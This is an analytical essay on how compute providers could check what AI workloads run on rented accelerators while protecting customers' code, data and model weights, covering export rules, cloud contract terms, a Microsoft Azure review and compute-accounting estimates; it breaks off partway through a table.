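# Confidentiality of Customer Code, Data and Model Weights When AI Workloads Are Monitored

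## What runs on an accelerator and who is able to see it

Most large-scale AI work runs on accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the arithmetic of AI much faster than an ordinary processor. Many of the organisations that use these chips rent them from a compute provider, often a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The renting customer is called a tenant, and a program running on particular machines is called a workload. The two kinds of workload that matter most here are training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, by running data through it many times. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

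Governments and compute providers sometimes want to know what a workload is doing. It might be training a very large model, serving a company under export restrictions, or running a tool for breaking into other people's computers. The same machines also hold the code, data and model weights that AI companies guard most closely, along with their users' private messages. A check that reads everything on the machine would identify the workload, but it would also expose all of this to whoever runs the check.

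### What the machines hold

Monitoring an AI workload could expose the customer's code, training data and model weights, as well as end users' personal data. Where each of these is located depends on whether the machine is training or serving a model.

An AI server is an ordinary computer (the host, with its own processor, memory and disk) with several accelerators attached, each with its own fast memory. When training starts, the host loads the code from disk and sends compiled pieces of it to the accelerators. The training data is usually too big for one machine, so it stays on networked storage, and the host fetches it, converts it into numbers and sends it to the accelerators in batches. The weights stay in accelerator memory for the whole run, along with other values needed to update them. In a common set-up, each weight takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient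 (the direction of the next correction), and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, which fills twenty 80-gigabyte accelerators before any data is loaded. Developers therefore spread the model over many chips, which exchange gradients or pieces of the weights across the network at every step. The run also periodically saves a copy of the weights to disk, called a checkpoint, so that it can restart after a crash, and this is about the most convenient form of the weights for a thief.

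Inference is simpler. The host loads the weights once, about 200 gigabytes for the same model at two bytes each, and they stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. The training data is no longer there, apart from whatever the model has memorised. What arrives instead is personal data. A user's prompt travels over the internet in encrypted form, the serving software decrypts it in host memory, and the accelerator then builds up a cache of intermediate results from the conversation. The answer goes back by the same route, and copies of both prompt and answer may end up on disk in a log. (Training can involve personal data too, if the developer trained on web pages or on old conversations.)

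Encryption protects data on a stolen disk or a tapped cable, but it ordinarily does not protect data in memory while a chip is computing, because the chip has to work on unencrypted numbers. Trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas that the machine's operator cannot read, are meant to protect data during computation. Without them, whoever controls the layer beneath the workload can read it.

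### Who can see what

End users see only their own prompts, the answers, and how long the answers took. The company serving the model sees every user's prompts and answers, and if it runs its own model, it also holds the weights and code. A company that builds an app on someone else's model has its users' conversations but no access to the weights.

The chip vendor wrote the firmware and drivers, so it has deep influence over what the hardware can report. But once it has sold the chip, it normally sees nothing of the workload unless the owner installs software that sends readings back. A government sees even less on its own. It has company filings, export paperwork, perhaps satellite pictures of the building and a figure for its electricity supply. To learn more, it has to ask or compel one of the other parties.

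That leaves the compute provider, whose view varies enormously with what it is selling.

| Type of service | What the provider controls | What it sees in the normal course of business | What its control would let it reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The host and the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among tenants | Chips reserved, hours billed, network and storage volume, power draw | The tenant's memory, through the hypervisor |
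| Bare-metal server | The building, power, network, and a small management controller in each server | Much the same, with temperature and power from the controller | Little by ordinary software while the tenant holds the machine; more with physical access |
| Managed model service | The whole stack, including the software that runs the model | Prompts and answers pass through its software in readable form | Everything the service handles, usually including the weights |
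| The developer's own data centre | Everything | Everything | Everything, while outsiders depend on what the company tells them |

The last column shows what a provider is technically able to see. A provider that used this access casually would be breaking its contracts and probably the law. Anyone designing checks still has to distinguish what the provider cannot see from what it has promised not to look at, because the two need different safeguards.

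The first row needs qualifying because providers commonly hand a whole GPU over to the tenant's virtual machine. The tenant's driver then runs the chip, and the provider loses its usual software access to readings such as how busy the chip is. A provider that can read a tenant's memory may therefore still lack a routine reading of the tenant's GPU utilisation.

### Why anyone wants to check

Training runs were the first target of monitoring. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the US government their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. If H100s run at 40 per cent of that rate in practice, 30,000 of them would take a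 little over three months to reach the threshold.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the order also called for US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. The customer-identification rule was still a draft when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

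Export controls have since become the main reason to look at what runs on an accelerator. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in a third country. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If the report is right, three companies stood between the chip vendor and the workload's users or overlapped with those users, and a regulator could not tell from the name on the building whose work the chips were doing.

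Misuse is the third concern, and the hardest to define. It includes attacks on computer networks and help with weapons. Such workloads are harmful because of their content, and a model writing malicious code can show much the same pattern of power use as one writing tax advice.

### The duties in force in December 2026

#### United States

The US rule that most directly affects compute providers is less than three weeks old. It addresses a gap that the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. The bureau repeated that view in 2014.

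The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips that the sender knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to restricted customers. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence when it does so. One that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

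Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across all sites that an operator has linked into one system. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the bureau plainly intends to cover much more than the giant training runs of the 2023 order.

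To apply the rule, a data centre operator has to establish three facts about a customer, some harder to establish than others. The first is who ultimately owns the customer, which the operator checks through documents; the bureau demands "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. The second is how much computing power the customer can use. Because the threshold is based on capacity, not operations performed, the operator can mostly work this out from the number and type of chips in the contract, without taking readings from the chips. The third is whether the customer's chips are running a commercial recommender system, a program that picks products or posts for online shops and social media, because the bureau exempts these systems. That depends on the workload itself, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to either believe the customer or find some way to check.

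Parts of the rule may still change, as the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". The rule also formally removes most of a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced, including a special export classification for model weights.

Other US duties are less directly relevant. Licence conditions for certain chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the recipient to run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are aimed at the most powerful models and their developers,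 and do not require cloud companies to inspect their tenants.

The White House has leaned towards cooperation with AI companies. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that a June 2026 order asks the companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. When the administration presented an industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

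Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, is the pending bill closest to workload checks. It would allow cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Reporting would be voluntary, so each provider would decide how hard to look for misuse.

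#### European Union and China

The EU's AI Act puts the reporting duty on the developer. A company whose general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the old American threshold, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company counts the operations itself, and the Act does not require its compute provider to check the count. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, forbids governments to impose a general obligation on hosting companies to monitor what their customers store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A duty to read every tenant's files would conflict with that ban, but a duty to read power meters on clusters above a certain size might not, though the wording about signs of illegal activity leaves this open to dispute.

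China's rules apply to networks and public services, and set no threshold based on the number of computing operations. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to give technical support to the police and state-security authorities. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The inspectors must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential. This approach is very different from the one under discussion in the West, because it lets the state see the content and relies on a duty of confidentiality to protect it.

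### The case for making providers the checkers

Nearly all of these duties depend on companies describing themselves accurately. Heim and colleagues started from that weakness, since AI companies are more tempted to slant their reports as the stakes rise. They proposed using compute providers, which already meter their customers' usage, as a second source of information. Their proposal borrows from banks, which must identify customers and act against illicit flows of money, and from airlines, which keep passenger records and refuse to board some people.

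Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects weights, code and data against theft. As a record keeper, it retains high-level facts about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident. As a verifier, it actively checks who a customer is and what kind of work the customer is doing, for example whether a company that reported no large training run is conducting one. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

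A provider can keep records of a customer's usage without reporting them to the government. One proposal is that, in many cases, the provider should hold the information and release it only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. Automatic reports would be reserved for cases like very large training runs. This matters a good deal for confidentiality because it determines whether a tenant's usage history is held only by a company it already deals with or also in a government database.

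The proposal applies only to the few customers with enough computing power to build or deploy frontier models. It includes companies that run their own data centres, so that a developer cannot exempt itself by calling its use internal. It excludes services that only offer access to a ready-made model, where the provider handles the prompts anyway.

The whole scheme depends on a technical claim by Heim and colleagues that providers can learn two properties of a workload from non-confidential information they largely already have. These are its type, such as large-scale training or inference, and the amount of computing power it has consumed. Billing records and basic hardware readings would be enough, without opening the customer's files. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently determine which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without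 direct access to code and data. They often qualify their claims with "likely", and they list evasion by customers among the unsolved problems.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both workload classification and workload verification as open problems. Its co-authors include Heim, Fist and Robert Trager, who all contributed to the 2024 proposal. The paper also warns that hardware monitoring built to watch the largest developers could be used to surveil individuals using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

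The 2024 claim depends mostly on the word "non-confidential". A provider holds power readings and network volumes because it needs them to run the building and bill customers, but they may not be harmless when someone studies them closely for another purpose. Readings detailed enough to separate training from inference may also reveal something about the model, while less detailed readings may make it easy for a customer to hide a training run. The claim requires a level of detail in between, at which a check reliably reveals the type and size of a workload and little else. Does that level exist on real hardware, when customers have a reason to cheat?

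## What cloud contracts promise about customer content

A compute provider's contracts largely determine whether it may take readings that might distinguish training from inference, and with whom it may share them. These contracts divide the data on the provider's systems roughly into two categories. Customer content is what a customer puts on the service or produces with it, including code, training data, weights, prompts and outputs. Service data is what the provider records about use of the service, such as hours billed, chips reserved and network volume. Providers use different names for these categories and draw the line between them in slightly different places, and some of the readings a workload check would use fit neither category.

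### Four sets of standard terms

AWS (2026) makes the plainest promise, in a customer agreement last revised on 1 June. It agrees to open or use a customer's content only where "necessary" to run the service or to obey the law or a binding government order. Content means the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS, and any "computational results" the customer derives from them. A model trained on AWS is such a result, so its weights are content even though nobody uploaded them.

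Google's terms of service commit it to processing customer data only as its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* allows. The addendum limits processing to providing, securing and monitoring the services, plus whatever else the customer instructs. Google (2025) defines customer data to include data that the customer derives through the service, which again includes trained weights. Google uses a separate term, "Customer Application", for software that a customer creates or hosts, and the promise about processing does not mention it. Uploaded code probably still counts as customer data, since the customer provides it through the service, but a developer whose main secret is its training code might want written confirmation.

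Microsoft sets out its commitments in a data protection addendum, and Microsoft (2026) lists a new edition dated November. Microsoft says it processes customers' data to provide its products, on the customer's documented instructions, and to run its own business. Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* separates customer data from service-generated and diagnostic data, but adds that Microsoft uses all of these categories for a limited set of business operations. In recent editions of the addendum, Microsoft has limited those operations to purposes such as billing and capacity planning, and has committed not to analyse the content of customer data when carrying them out.

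Oracle leaves itself the most room to collect customer content through monitoring. Oracle (2017) promised to protect the confidentiality of customer content under its own security practices, and that remains the core of its commitment. But Oracle also monitors its services continuously, and under a standard clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of SERVICE MONITORING, ANALYSES AND ORACLE SOFTWARE Clause in Contracts*, the monitoring tools do not collect or store content "except as needed for such purposes". These purposes usually include operating the service and detecting illegal acts and breaches of Oracle's acceptable-use policy. A separate privacy policy covers Oracle's own operating records.

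| Provider | Promise about content | Main exceptions | Data about use, and what the provider may do with it | Notice of a government demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No access or use | Maintaining or providing the service; law or a binding order | "Account Information" (names, contacts, billing details), used under a privacy notice; no term for telemetry | Yes, unless notice would break the law or the order |
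| Google Cloud | Processing only to provide, secure and monitor the services, and on the customer's instructions | Investigating possible breaches of the acceptable-use policy; logging prompts that automated tools flag as abuse; legal process | "Service Data", defined as personal information; billing, operation, improvement, protecting customers and the public, legal duties | Commercially reasonable efforts, unless Google determines that notice could violate the legal process, obstruct an investigation or lead to serious harm |
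| Microsoft Azure | Processing to provide the products on documented instructions, and for limited business operations | Disclosure that the law requires | Service-generated and diagnostic data; running the service and the same business operations | Prompt notice with a copy of the demand, unless the law forbids it (wording of the 2025 edition) |
| Oracle | Confidentiality under its security practices | Monitoring for threats, illegal acts and breaches of policy; law | "Systems Operations Data" (logs and usage statistics); security, fraud, checking compliance with terms, research, legally mandated reporting | Promised for personal information in the customer's data, but not for Systems Operations Data |

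These terms apply to customers who click "accept", whereas the largest AI developers mostly negotiate their own contracts. Under Google's terms, a customer who has signed an offline version is bound by that version instead. Negotiated contracts matter even more at the specialist GPU clouds. CoreWeave reported in its 2025 stock-market prospectus that long-term committed contracts brought in 96 per cent of its 2024 revenue, and that Microsoft alone accounted for 62 per cent. What such a provider may look at depends on a handful of private agreements, so its website terms are a poor guide. Someone judging a check on frontier training should therefore ask for the signed contract and, if the customer is itself a cloud company, for that company's contract with whoever uses the chips.

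The damages a customer could recover for a broken promise also vary by provider. AWS excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and caps other damages at the previous twelve months' fees, although for customers in the European Union neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These terms give little protection to a developer whose weights cost more to produce than it pays AWS in a year. Google applies a similar cap but lifts it for infringement of the other party's intellectual property, which it defines to include trade secrets.

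Before acting on improper access to its content, a customer would have to find out about it. Google shares reports by an outside auditor that it appoints, and lets customers conduct their own audits where privacy law requires it. Oracle allows at most one customer audit a year, at the customer's expense, and only where the order provides for one. Such audits mostly test whether a company has sound access controls and follows them, and could easily miss a single instance of improper access. End users have even less recourse, because neither AWS nor Google gives them any rights under the contract, even when the content is their own conversations.

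### Where a workload check falls

A check that relies on billing records and power readings does not involve customer content at any of the four providers. It is less obvious what rules govern those readings.

AWS's standard agreement contains almost nothing about readings that AWS takes from its own equipment. A power reading, for example, is neither customer content nor Account Information, which covers only what the customer supplies when opening or running an account. The confidentiality clause does not help the customer, because it only requires the customer to protect AWS's secrets. AWS could analyse how a customer's chips draw power without breaking any promise in the agreement, but it has not asked the customer's permission to do so.

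Google's Service Data includes usage, operational status and performance metrics, and Google discloses that it runs algorithms over this data to recognise patterns. Its privacy notice limits how Service Data can be used and shared. (Some customers sign a further addendum that replaces Google's list of purposes with a different one.) But Google defines Service Data as personal information, and the power draw of a cluster of 5,000 GPUs is hard to describe as personal information about anybody. If it isn't personal information, the notice's limits don't apply to it. A tenant could argue that the power reading is its confidential information under the main terms. However, those terms protect information that one party discloses to the other and exclude information that the recipient develops independently, and a meter reading could fairly be described as independently developed.

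Oracle's policy comes closest to explicitly authorising a check. It defines Systems Operations Data to include logs, statistics and aggregated information about the use of Oracle's services, and the permitted uses include confirming that customers comply with their terms and making reports required by law. The policy is mainly about personal information in these records, so it shares some of Google's problem, but a customer would have little reason to be surprised if Oracle used the records to estimate how much computing the customer had done.

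Reading source code, opening a checkpoint or sampling prompts is access to content at all of these companies and needs an exception. AWS's definition of content includes software, so looking through the hypervisor to see which program a tenant is running is also access to content under that definition. Reading the data in network packets is access to content too, unlike counting the packets. If a utilisation reading requires a small program inside the tenant's virtual machine, it should be treated as needing the tenant's consent, which the tenant can give by installing the program.

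Google already restricts one type of workload by contract. Customers may not mine cryptocurrency without its written approval, and Google cannot enforce that rule without some way of telling mining from other work. It also forbids customers to split one application across several accounts to avoid fees, or to use its services in ways that breach export-control law. It may terminate a contract immediately if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken that law. AWS relies more on customers' own assurances. Its customers declare that they are not on a sanctions list and accept sole responsibility for the legality of how they use the service.

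### Whether an exception would cover classification for a regulator

If a regulator asked compute providers to report every tenant training a model above some size, Google's contract exceptions for security and suspected abuse would not let it go through every tenant's files to sort training from inference. Google may process customer data to "secure" its services, but a large, lawful training run does not threaten the data centre. Google may also review customers' applications and data when investigating a potential breach of its acceptable-use policy. That would let it examine a tenant it suspected of running attacks, but most tenants have given no cause for suspicion.

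Even the narrower right is disputable, because the 2025 edition of Google's terms gives the data processing addendum priority over the rest of the contract, and the addendum does not list policy investigations as a purpose. Google would presumably answer that investigating abuse is part of securing and monitoring the service, or that the addendum requires processing "in accordance with" an agreement that includes the right to investigate.

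The legal exception is stronger, but it allows AWS to use content only where that is necessary to comply with the law. If a statute required a count of operations and billing records could supply it, AWS would not need to open customers' files. Better classification from telemetry would therefore weaken the legal ground for reading code or weights, which should give developers a reason to want it to work.

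The exception also applies only when the provider has a legal obligation. AWS may terminate a customer immediately to comply with the "requests of governmental entities", but it may disclose content only when the law or a binding order requires it. Voluntary reporting, which the Cloud Security Act would permit, creates no such obligation, so the exception would not cover it at AWS. November's export rule probably would not create one either. An operator that wants to confirm that a restricted customer is running an exempt recommender system can apply for a licence or ask the customer for proof instead of inspecting content. The customer can also authorise the check. Google's addendum, for example, treats a customer's written instructions as a basis for processing once Google acknowledges them.

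For service data, US law is stricter than the contracts in one respect. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving a government even non-content records about their customers without legal process, the customer's consent or another exception. The Act leaves them largely free to give the same records to anyone else. A provider that volunteered a tenant's GPU hours to the Commerce Department might therefore break the law without breaching its contract. This may be one reason the sponsors of the Cloud Security Act want to expressly permit such disclosures.

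A provider that intends to classify workloads would do better to amend its terms than to rely on these exceptions. AWS would need to define a term for readings from its own equipment and list their permitted uses. Google would have to extend Service Data beyond personal information, and Oracle would have to promise notice when it discloses operating records, not only when it discloses personal data. A workable clause might read roughly as follows: "The provider will use billing records and hourly power readings to estimate whether reserved chips are training a model and how many operations they have performed. It will not read customer content to do this. It will report the estimate only where the law requires, and will show the customer what it reported unless the law forbids that."

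Providers could make such a change quickly. AWS can modify its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. Material changes to Google's cloud terms normally take effect after 30 days. Google cannot change the addendum to expand its processing of personal data in customer content unless the law requires the change or the addendum expressly permits it. This limit does less to protect model weights and code, which may contain no personal data.

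### Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure and said it did so without opening the customer's files. On 6 August the Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper reported that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which it equated to about 200 million hours of audio. Nine days later Microsoft announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy, and pointed out that its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

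Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reported the first results to employees on 25 September. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not looked at the ministry of defence's content. Smith presented this as a matter of principle, saying that Microsoft respects its customers' privacy and so does not access their content in this kind of investigation. He did not say that Microsoft was technically unable to access the content, or base the decision on a particular contract clause.

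The review was still under way, but it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. Smith mentioned evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Based on this evidence, Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and continued the rest of its work for Israel.

Microsoft could have learned from its bills and usage records how much the ministry stored, in which country, and since when. Azure charges separately for each AI service, so a bill also shows whether a customer bought transcription or translation, for example. Emails can reveal what a customer told Microsoft's engineers it wanted to build. But these records could not show whose voices were in the files, or whether the files were recordings of calls at all. The 11,500 terabytes could instead have held about five million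 hours of high-definition video at a typical bit rate, which a military might store for quite different reasons.

Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not reach, partly because of Microsoft's commitments to customers. Microsoft's records made a specific allegation credible enough to act on, which is easier than discovering the conduct unprompted. An earlier review partly supports this. In May 2025, after interviewing employees and assessing documents, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. The two reviews addressed different questions, so the second does not refute the first. Still, finding nothing in a search of business records is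 weak evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly when nobody has told the searchers what to look for.

A regulator planning to classify rented GPUs should be careful with this precedent. Microsoft was looking at a customer that bought named services and discussed its plans with Microsoft's staff. A tenant renting bare GPUs gets much the same bill whether it trains a model or serves one, and may never tell anyone which it is doing. The search also reduced confidentiality, even though it did not examine customer content, because outside lawyers read internal correspondence about a military customer's systems. That correspondence may well be more sensitive than a log of the customer's power use.

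The customer also had time to move its data. The Guardian reported in September that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft disabled anything. In this case the warning came from published allegations, but a contractual duty of immediate notice could similarly warn a customer of a regulator's inquiry.

### The 2024 proposal to identify customers and report training runs

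The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 29 January 2024 would have made a similar inquiry a standing duty. US providers of rented computing infrastructure, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to identify their customers and determine which were foreign. They would have collected names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account, along with details of the beneficial owners. The rule would also have required a report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model with capabilities that could assist malicious cyber activity.

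A provider would have had to report such a transaction within 15 days of when it took place or when the provider learned of it. The report would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected dates of the run, and the customer's security practices, including its policies for protecting weights. The provider could have calculated the number of operations, at least roughly, from its own records, but it would have had to ask the customer about its security practices.

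The Commerce proposal's definition of knowledge put pressure on providers to inspect workloads, although the proposal did not openly require it. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and the department could infer it from a provider's wilful avoidance of facts. US law on child sexual abuse material sets a clearer limit, since a provider must report material it learns of but the statute expressly does not require it to search. Under the Commerce proposal, a provider that held detailed power readings and chose not to analyse them might have had to explain why. A provider that never took such readings would have been safer, so a rule meant to make training visible would have given providers a reason not to take them.

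Trade groups for cloud and software companies objected in their comments that an infrastructure provider generally cannot see whether a tenant is training a model, let alone what the model could do. They also warned that finding out could mean breaking promises to customers. Critics concerned with privacy focused on the identity checks, which would require companies to collect and keep personal details about people who can now rent a server with little more than an email address and a payment card.

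The industry's objection is sound on capabilities. A provider cannot tell from bills or power readings whether a model can find software flaws, and the proposal made its reporting duty depend on capabilities of that kind. The objection is much less convincing on scale. A provider that leases 10,000 GPUs to one customer for four months knows how many operations those chips could have performed, which is enough to rule out most tenants. Heim and colleagues went further than the department, proposing that providers also record and validate the use of computing by domestic customers at the frontier so that the government could notice domestic risks.

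The rule is not in force. Its provision on reporting training runs was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked. Its provision on identifying customers is based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could in principle still pursue that provision. For now, the export rule of November 2026 partly serves the same purpose by requiring operators to check who owns a restricted customer, but it does not restore the reporting of training runs.

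### Whether a promise about content is enough

The case for classifying workloads under existing terms is that providers would need to collect little new data. Heim and colleagues note that providers already gather data on customers and workloads for billing, marketing, service analysis and optimisation, and to meet legal obligations. If a provider may use a customer's usage history to decide what to sell it next, a coarse estimate made for public safety hardly seems more intrusive. The estimate also leaves the promise about customer content intact, and most customers would not be reported as a result of it.

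Cloud contracts sort data by where it came from. They protect what the customer supplied or produced, but mostly not the service data that the provider measured. The promise therefore doesn't protect a secret that service data reveals. For example, if a provider could work out the size of an unreleased model from its power readings, it would learn something the developer guards closely without opening any protected file. How far this is possible depends on the readings, but nothing in the AWS agreement would forbid it.

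US courts have considered a similar question about telephone records. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed police to collect, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled, partly because the caller had already given them to the phone company. In 2018 it declined to extend that reasoning to mobile-phone location records, because a long series of them could be used to reconstruct a person's movements in detail. Both cases concerned individuals and the state, so they don't settle the question for cloud providers and their corporate tenants. But in the second case the Court accepted that records can deserve protection because of what someone can infer from them, regardless of who created them.

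Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI models while renting chips to competing developers. Google may use Service Data to improve its cloud services, Oracle may use operating data for research and development, and AWS reserves the right to develop products that compete with its customers'. None of this shows that any of them has studied a rival's training runs, but it gives a tenant reason to ask who inside the provider would see the results of a workload check, as well as what would reach the government.

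The reply is persuasive as a criticism of the contracts, which leave the most useful readings almost unregulated. It is weaker as an objection to classification, because the provider holds many of those readings whether or not it classifies anything, and a clause that named them would protect tenants more than current contracts do. The objection becomes much stronger if classification leads the provider to take readings more often, keep them longer or combine them in new ways. A contract that permits classification should therefore specify which readings the provider takes, how often, and what it may calculate from them, because a monthly total of GPU hours and a power trace sampled every millisecond could both count as service data.

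## Choosing the least revealing data that answers the question

The readings a contract should permit depend on what the regulator wants to find out. A provider can rule out a very large training run using figures from the customer's bill, but finding out which data went into a model requires inspecting the customer's files or finding a substitute for inspection. A check built around whatever readings are available will probably collect more than it needs.

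### Five levels of data

Heim and colleagues sort the data a provider could use into five levels, based on conversations with providers and on their privacy policies. The survey dates from early 2024, so some providers may collect more today. The table lists the levels from least to most revealing about a workload. A cluster is a group of servers linked so they can work on one job.

| Level | Examples | Does the provider already have it? | What it helps establish | What it can expose |
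|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it | Who is renting the chips | Personal data about the customer's staff |
| Billing and hardware configuration | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | The most computing the customer could have done | Budget, and the size and timing of large projects |
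| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips were busy, and whether they were working together | The rhythm of the job and how the developer spreads it over the chips |
| Server readings | How heavily each chip uses its cores and memory | At some providers | A closer count of operations; training or inference | The efficiency of the developer's software, and possibly details of the model |
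| Code and data | Source code, training data, training settings | No | Which model or dataset the customer used | The trade secrets themselves, and any personal data in the files |

Customer identity comes first because it reveals almost nothing about the workload, but it is still sensitive. To add up a company's computing use, a regulator needs to know which company it is and who owns it. The regulator does not need the payment card or the IP addresses engineers log in from, so the provider can leave these out.

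Detail also matters within each level, since the third row includes both hourly and millisecond power readings. Heim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that analysing certain server-level readings could expose details of the customer's data. Those readings are also the hardest to get when the tenant's own driver controls the GPU, so a check that doesn't need them avoids a practical problem as well as a confidentiality problem.

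### Matching questions to data

A provider can use billing records to rule out nearly every customer as having trained a model above a given threshold, because very few rent enough chips to do so. It doesn't need to investigate the customers it rules out.

It is harder to establish whether a customer trained anything, because the bill looks much the same either way. The provider normally needs cluster readings and perhaps server readings, and even then its classifier will make mistakes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a partial workaround, in which a data centre operator shows that enough of its chip time went to permitted work that too little remains for a prohibited run. Suppose a customer's chips could have performed 2×10^26 operations in a quarter, and the customer shows that 60 per cent of that capacity went on serving users. The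 rest could have performed at most 0.8×10^26 operations, which is below the old American threshold, so nobody needs to classify that work.

The provider can sometimes apply the same approach to the hardware configuration. A large training run needs fast links between servers, so a group of chips with strictly limited links to the outside cannot take part in a larger parallel run. The provider knows where these links are because it built the network.

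A provider normally needs a customer's files to determine which model the customer ran or which dataset it trained on, because these are questions about content. Heim and colleagues think that confidential computing, which runs workloads inside trusted execution environments, may eventually let customers prove such facts without handing over the files.

Judging whether a use was harmful normally requires content too, and the size of the workload is a poor guide. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. They suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its company filings and other business records, which could flag a small biology laboratory that rents far more chips than its work seems to require. They rate this method as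 not invasive but low in effectiveness, because a front company can claim a line of business that justifies the chips. A mismatch gives a provider a reason to question the customer but does not show what the chips did.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer or workload has used. The basic formula is short:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

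Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. It is well below 100 per cent in training because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent.

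In the theoretical version of the method, the provider takes the chips and hours from its billing records and assumes a utilisation. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, is 9.89×10^14 operations per second. At 34 per cent utilisation, it achieves about 3.36×10^14 operations per second, or about 2.61×10^21 operations over a 90-day run (7.776 million seconds). Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations in that time would take roughly 38,000 chips.

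Heim and colleagues give about 60,000 H100s for the same threshold, period and utilisation. They do not state the peak speed they used, but their answer implies about 6.3×10^14 operations per second, which is too low for an H100. Even the slower version, sold as a plug-in card, has a peak of about 7.6×10^14, which would lower the answer to 50,000. The difference matters if somebody uses the number to decide which customers to look at. A customer with 45,000 H100s would fall below a cutoff of 60,000, yet under the original assumptions it could perform nearly 1.2×10^26 operations in the 90 days.

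The answer also depends considerably on the number format and the utilisation. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers already use in training.

| Number format | Utilisation | H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 65,000 |
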